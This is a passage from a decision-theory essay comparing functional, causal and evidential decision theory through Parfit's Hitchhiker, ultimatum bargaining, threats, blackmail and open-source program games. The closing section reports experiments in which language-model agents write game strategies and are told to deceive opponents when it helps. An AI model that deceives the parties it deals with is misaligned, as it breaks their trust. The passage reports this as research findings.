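The simulation also included six runs with random prizes and with predictors anywhere between 50% and 100% accurate. FDT quickly took over in three of them, in which the least accurate predictor was right 68.9% of the time. The other three are not necessarily failures. If the predictor's accuracy is a, a follower of FDT leaves the smaller prize behind only when

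smaller prize / larger prize < 2 − 1/a.

With a 60% accurate predictor, for example, the smaller prize has to be less than a third of the larger one. About 39% of random settings break this condition. Followers of both theories then take both boxes and earn the same amount.

These results confirm that people who would pay do better when others can partly read their intentions. Few defenders of CDT would dispute this, but they deny that doing better in this way makes it rational to pay. A simulation in which the highest-earning agents multiply can't test whether paying is rational.

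The simulation also has no agents like Schwarz's. Agents that always left the smaller prize, out of habit or because they disliked taking it, would have earned as much as the followers of FDT in the main run. Natural selection would favour all of them equally, whatever their reasons, because it acts only on what agents do.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* also suggests that pressures like these may have shaped moral feeling, an idea close to Frank's account of guilt and sympathy. Norms such as honour may have become part of how people make choices, through evolution or culture, so that people don't need to bind themselves each time. This is plausible, but it fits Schwarz's view at least as well as it fits FDT. If people want to act honourably, an honourable person who pays the driver is doing what she most wants.

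The suggestion also weakens one reason to think the hitchhiker ought to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares note that refusing goes against many people's intuitions. But if our ancestors did better when they felt bound to repay a rescuer, we would probably have that feeling whether or not paying was rational. The same doubt applies to our intuitions about Bomb, since natural selection would have made people recoil from fire whichever theory of choice is correct.

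## Promises, prices and threats when one's policy is known

So far the driver has mostly asked for $1,000. But in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* he is selfish and gives the ride only if it benefits him, so he has no reason to ask for only $1,000 if he can see that his passenger would pay more. With a driver who is 99% accurate, she does better as a payer than as a refuser at any price up to about $989,900. Suppose he can see this limit and asks for all of it. She gets the ride 99% of the time and is then left with about $10,100, so her expected gain is about $10,000, the same as a refuser's. The hitchhiker's trustworthiness makes a very valuable bargain possible, but the driver takes nearly all the gain.

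The hitchhiker would therefore also like the driver to know that she turns down prices above some lower figure. Similarly, if an agent can benefit from predictably keeping costly promises, she may also benefit from predictably refusing costly demands when threatened.

### Bargaining over the fare

Suppose again that the trip costs the driver $600 and, for simplicity, that every hitchhiker keeps her word and openly turns down a fare she won't pay. Any fare between $600 and $1,000,000 then leaves both driver and hitchhiker better off than no ride, and they have $999,400 to divide.

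Economists study this kind of bargain with the ultimatum game. In the version described in Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an experimenter provides $10 and one player proposes how to divide it. The other player can accept the division or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. Arbital compares this to selling the only used car in town to the only buyer. If the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, they could agree on any price from $5,001 to $7,999, and no competing offers narrow the range.

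Both CDT and EDT tell the responder to accept $1, because the only alternative is nothing. A proposer who knows that she follows either theory will offer her $1. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* simplifies the game to a fair offer of $50 and an unfair offer of $20, which leaves the proposer $80. He will offer $20 if he expects her to accept either offer, and $50 if he knows she would refuse $20. Her willingness to refuse therefore gains her $30 without her having to refuse anything.

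Most people are harder to exploit than CDT and EDT would make them. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *ultimatum game*, responders almost always accept $5 out of $10 but refuse more often as offers get lower, and 85% of proposers offer at least $4. Responders are far more likely to accept $2 if they know the rules prevented a higher offer, so they don't refuse just because the sum is small. Arioli, Lucchetti and Valente give the usual explanation, that people who feel unfairly treated can act against strict rationality, and use an evolutionary model to show when responders will tend to refuse unfair offers. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* disputes that such refusals are irrational. Under logical decision theory, a reputation for refusing low offers is a reputation for being rational rather than usefully irrational.

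Suppose the hitchhiker in the desert turns down any fare above $5,000. A driver who is sure of this will ask for $5,000, because asking for more would earn him nothing. He makes $4,400, and she keeps $995,000.

But the driver has to be very sure that a traveller would refuse a high price before he offers a low one. Suppose that half of travellers would agree to $900,000, the other half would refuse anything above $5,000, and the driver names one fixed price. If he can tell the two groups apart with 99% accuracy, a traveller who seems to have the low limit still has a 1% chance of being willing to pay $900,000. Asking for $900,000 is therefore worth 0.01 × $899,400, or $8,994, to him, while asking for $5,000 is worth only $4,400. He asks for $900,000, and 99% of the travellers who seem to have the low limit refuse and stay in the desert. To get an offer she would accept, the hitchhiker needs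 a limit of at least about $9,600. If the driver were only 60% accurate, she would need a limit of about $360,000. A hitchhiker who means to bargain hard therefore has even more reason to want a perceptive driver than a hitchhiker who only means to pay.

The limit helps her only if the driver adjusts his price to it. If he always charges $900,000, refusing will leave her in the desert without lowering the fare. A follower of FDT has to ask what he would have charged if her decision function had a different output. She should be someone who refuses $900,000 if he sets his price by predicting what she will accept, but she should pay it if the price is fixed. She may not know which kind of driver she has met, and a driver who adjusts his prices has an incentive to pretend that he doesn't. If she believes him, she will agree to nearly anything, and he can predict this when he sets his price.

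A firm limit is also dangerous if the two parties disagree slightly about what price is fair. Arbital's introduction to logical decision theory mentions a softer policy for the ultimatum game: refuse an offer of $4 out of $10 with 17% probability. The proposer would then keep $6 only 83% of the time, for an average of $4.98, so he does slightly better by offering $5. *Probabilistic Negotiation* recommends announcing in advance how likely you are to walk away at each price, so that the other party can work out what to offer.

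If the hitchhiker thinks $5,000 is fair, she can accept each higher price just rarely enough that the driver expects to make less than $4,400 from it. She would accept $6,000 about 81% of the time and $900,000 about once in 205 times. This is better than a firm limit if the driver honestly thinks $6,000 is fair, because they will probably still reach a deal, but it leaves her with a 19% chance of dying over a $1,000 difference. Walking away that often is reasonable for someone buying a used car, but for the hitchhiker it is reasonable only if she is almost certain that her policy will bring the price down.

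### Warnings and threats

Parfit distinguishes warnings from threats, which helps to describe the driver's side of the bargain. Suppose I say that I will do something unless you do what I ask. Parfit calls my statement a warning if carrying it out would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both of us.

A driver who says he will leave unless the fare covers his $600 cost is giving a warning, because he would lose money by taking the hitchhiker for less. If he says he will leave unless she pays $900,000, when she would have paid $1,000, he is making a threat, because leaving her would lose him a $400 profit and cost her $999,000. If he said the same to someone who would never pay anything, it would be only a warning, because he would lose nothing by leaving her.

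A driver who is never self-denying can't make this threat work on a hitchhiker who can read him as well as he reads her. She can offer $1,000 and wait, because she knows he would rather make $400 than nothing. To make it work, he needs to be what Parfit calls a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. Such a person is otherwise never self-denying, so he makes a threat only when he expects to gain from it. One of Parfit's examples is very close to the desert case. A person whose help is essential to a joint project says he won't cooperate unless he gets the largest share, and the others give it to him because refusing would be worse for them.

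Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when she knows that doing so will be worse for her. If the driver can see that the hitchhiker is like this, he won't threaten her, because she would ignore the threat, he would carry it out, and he would lose a fare.

He tests this answer with a story called *My Slavery*. Two people, "you" and "I", share a desert island. Both are transparent, and both are never self-denying until you make yourself a threat-fulfiller. You have a bomb that could blow up the island, and you force me to work for you by threatening to set it off. The only limit is that you must leave my life worth living, because otherwise I would have no reason to give in. Killing you wouldn't help, since the bomb goes off unless you regularly dial a secret number. So I turn myself into a threat-ignorer, which requires me to believe that it is always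 rational to ignore threats. You can see that I have changed, so you stop threatening me and I am free.

Then, by bad luck, you forget for a moment that I have changed, and threaten to blow us both up unless I hand over a coconut I have just picked. I know you will do it, but I refuse, and we both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to make myself a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse you the coconut. He concludes that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to make oneself believe it was rational.

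The islander is a harder case for Parfit's opponents than the man who drinks the drug during the robbery. Unlike the drugged man, the islander thinks clearly, and you left him alone only because he really would refuse. In both respects he is like the hitchhiker at the cash machine. If it seems obvious that he should hand over the coconut, it is hard to argue that the hitchhiker should pay just because her policy was good.

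But he gives up his life to keep a coconut, while she gives up $1,000 after gaining $1,000,000. Gauthier's 1994 test, which releases people from assurances that have left them worse off, would take account of this difference. Under that test, the islander should hand over the coconut if he has had one day of freedom. If he has had thirty good years, his policy has been worth having even if it kills him now, so he might have to refuse. A follower of FDT would instead ask how often you forget. If you forget rarely enough, and slavery is bad enough, he should refuse however long he has been free.

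### A world without deception

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks what would happen if everyone were transparent and could choose their dispositions. Everyone starts out never self-denying, and anyone can become trustworthy, a threat-fulfiller, a threat-ignorer, or any combination of these. How much a person gains from changing depends on other people's dispositions.

| Disposition | Most useful when | Least useful when | Effect on others |
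|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | everyone else is trustworthy | nobody else is | they often gain too |
| Threat-fulfiller | nobody else ignores threats | everyone else ignores them | those who give in lose |
| Threat-ignorer | everyone else carries out threats | nobody else does | those who would threaten her gain nothing from her |

Trustworthy people can make agreements that benefit everyone in them, so everybody would be better off if everybody became trustworthy. Threat-fulfillers gain only at other people's expense. Threat-ignorers gain only by avoiding losses, so being a threat-ignorer can never leave someone better off than she was before anyone made threats. Parfit thinks these differences explain why morality seems to require people to be trustworthy but doesn't generally require them to carry out threats or ignore them.

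Each person would nevertheless probably do best, at first, by acquiring all three dispositions. While the others are still never self-denying, she can exploit them with threats. When they begin to make threats too, she is protected because she ignores their threats. Parfit assumes the population is large, so her change doesn't cause everyone else to make the same change.

If everyone ignores threats, however, threats stop working. People still occasionally make one by mistake and then have to carry it out. Everyone may be worse off than if nobody had started carrying out or ignoring threats, although each had good reason to start. A person might then do better to stop being a threat-fulfiller, since she can no longer gain by it and might make a threat foolishly. But it would be very bad for her to stop ignoring threats while everyone else was disposed to carry them out. Parfit concludes that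 in a world without deception, each person would very probably do best as a trustworthy threat-ignorer.

Strong people can exploit weak ones using only warnings, because they may lose nothing by harming someone who won't give in. The weak could protect themselves with a defensive threat if they had a weapon that would destroy both sides and were transparently willing to use it. Parfit suggests that this may be partly why the French general Pierre Gallois welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons. But the protection would disappear if the strong became threat-ignorers.

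Real people are only partly transparent, which makes it hard to convince others that one ignores threats. Ignoring a few small threats doesn't show that someone would ignore a large one, because she loses little by ignoring them and could be doing it to build a useful reputation. A hitchhiker who has often walked away from overpriced taxis has the same difficulty convincing a driver that she would rather die than pay $900,000.

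### The mechanical blackmail problem

Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to a case of blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. The program automatically sends the agent a letter demanding the money, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the letter. The agent has now received the letter.

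Followers of CDT and EDT pay the blackmailer, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. She can therefore safely blackmail them. Before she does, they would gladly spend money to bind themselves to refuse, just as they would bind themselves at the roadside to pay the driver.

A follower of FDT compares the two outputs of her decision function for the input "I have received the letter". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts this, starts the program and gets $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer starts the program only by mistake. Let e be the chance that she mistakes a refuser for a payer. Refusing then has an expected cost of e × $1,000,000, so the follower of FDT refuses when

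e × 1,000,000 < 1,000,

which is true whenever e is below 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an error rate of 0.09%. Refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses, even though she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They then say that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This must be a slip, because refusing costs only $110 on average at that rate. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 and paying is slightly better.

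An agent who follows FDT decides by the same reasoning to pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. In each problem, she supposes that her decision function outputs "pay" and asks what the other party would have done. The driver would have rescued her, and the blackmailer would have started the program. She doesn't need a separate rule for threats, and the fact that she made a promise only to the driver doesn't affect her decision.

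The case for refusing blackmail, however, depends on much more accurate prediction than the case for paying the driver. With the standard numbers, paying is the better policy for a hitchhiker whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, but refusing is the better policy for a blackmail victim only if the blackmailer recognises more than 99.9% of refusers. The thresholds differ because the hitchhiker spends $1,000 for a chance to gain $1,000,000, while the victim risks losing $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

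| Other party | Expected result of paying | Expected result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, 99% accurate | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| Blackmailer, 0.09% error rate | −$1,000 | −$900 |
| Blackmailer, 1% error rate | −$1,000 | −$10,000 |

So someone who follows FDT should pay a blackmailer who is as accurate as the standard driver. More generally, if the blackmailer demands d and publication would cost the victim D, the victim refuses only when the blackmailer's error rate e is less than d/D, so large demands are easier to refuse than small ones. The blackmailer can get almost $10,000 with a 1% error rate and almost $50,000 with a 5% error rate, so she may benefit if her victims think she makes more errors.

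The blackmailer's own risk limits this, because she too loses $1,000,000 if a victim refuses. At a 1% error rate, demanding $1,000 is profitable only if more than about 91% of her possible victims would pay, because each refuser she blackmails costs her as much as she makes from a thousand payers. This can also change what a victim should do. If most people refused, a selfish blackmailer with this error rate would give up blackmail, and refusers would face no risk from her. A victim then can't treat the 1% as a fixed fact about her, since it depends on what people like the victim would do.

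In Schwarz's blackmail case against FDT, you can escape ruin by paying $1, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then under FDT you should refuse only if the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one in a million refusers for payers. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, so the objection stands, but under FDT you should pay the $1 to any blackmailer who makes mistakes as often as a real person does.

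He also thinks there is another way to avoid being a target. In his main example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald were so proud that he would rather ruin them both than give in, refusing would be his best choice even under CDT, and Stormy would leave him alone. Pride protects a blackmail victim just as a conscience gets a hitchhiker her ride. But pride could also get the hitchhiker killed if it made her turn down a driver whose high price was fixed.

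A reputation for paying can attract demands for money even from people who make no threats. In another problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, a homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and would pay, or has termites and wouldn't. The letter explains this rule. Under EDT, she pays, because paying would be proof that her house is sound. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, which was settled before the predictor wrote. A homeowner who always pays such letters has termites as often as anyone else, and loses $1,000 each time she doesn't have them. Under both CDT and FDT, she refuses to pay.

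### When neither side will adapt

The driver who demands $900,000 falls between the honest driver and the blackmailer. By Parfit's definition he is threatening the hitchhiker, but if she pays, she is still $100,000 better off than if he had never come by, whereas a blackmailer's victim would be better off never having met him.

By the same definition, she threatens him if she says she will turn down the ride unless he lowers his price. If she then turns it down, both lose. Parfit notes that a threat-ignorer could be a threat-fulfiller who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. So if both ignore threats, she ignores his demand, he ignores her limit, and he drives off without her. They can't work out what price to agree on from the advice to ignore threats.

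Suppose that each can be either firm or flexible. The table gives the hitchhiker's result first and then the driver's profit.

| | Driver leaves unless she pays $900,000 | Driver will take $1,000 if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| She turns down anything above $1,000 | $0, $0 | $999,000, $400 |
| She will pay $900,000 if necessary | $100,000, $899,400 | some price in between |

The driver and the hitchhiker each do best by being firm while the other is flexible, so each wants to commit first and make sure the other knows it. The driver might swear an oath before he leaves home, and the hitchhiker might have sworn one before she entered the desert. But an early commitment helps only if the other person adapts to it. Under UDT, which picks the policy that looks best before any observation, she might already have decided never to give in to people who commit themselves in order to exploit her. The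 driver then gains nothing by swearing first. If he has made the same kind of decision about her, they reach no deal and she stays in the desert.

A person can also commit to ignoring the other person's commitments. On Parfit's island, I could free myself only because you hadn't threatened to ignore my becoming a threat-ignorer. Parfit says it was foolish of you not to make that threat. If you had, I could have tried to become someone who ignored it too, and we would have no obvious place to stop.

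If neither can be sure what the other will do, the hitchhiker is in the weaker position. She should give in to a demand for $900,000 once she is about 90% sure that the driver means it, because refusing risks a deal worth $100,000 to her. He should come down to $1,000 only if he is more than 99.95% sure that she would refuse to pay more, because insisting risks only a $400 profit. Someone who has little to lose from a failed bargain can more easily hold out, whichever of them committed first.

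FDT doesn't settle the matter as it stands. To choose a policy, the hitchhiker and the driver each have to know how the other's policy would differ if their own were different. It is clear whose policy depends on whose when only one of them predicts the other, but when each responds to the other, the theory needs a further account of which dependence to consider.

A similar gap appears if a blackmailer ignores predictions and sends the letter to everyone. Her error rate with refusers is then 100%, refusing costs $1,000,000, and by the simple calculation a follower of FDT should pay. But if followers of FDT always paid such blackmailers, a blackmailer could profit by making herself ignore predictions. If this is why she does it, predictably refusing her too would remove her reason and may be the better policy. If she does it out of spite or stupidity, refusing deters nobody and ruins the victim.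 The letter is the same in both cases, so a victim who follows FDT has to guess why the blackmailer ignores predictions. Schwarz thinks the victim should pay in both cases.

### Programs that can read each other

The most literal kind of known policy is a computer program that the other party can read. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Tennenholtz, who in 2004 studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other's code. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself form such an equilibrium, but a trivial difference between them would end their cooperation. Later researchers avoided this problem with a program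 that cooperates if it finds a proof, below a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the limit on length is high enough. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found more cooperation when programs had more information about each other. Reading code is difficult in practice, however, and *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that the top finishers in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code. Language models seem fairly good at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the best model predicted with 88% accuracy whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. They also had language-model agents write programs to play each other and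 revise them after reading the opponent's previous version. Agents told to deceive when it would help did not do much better than their opponents.
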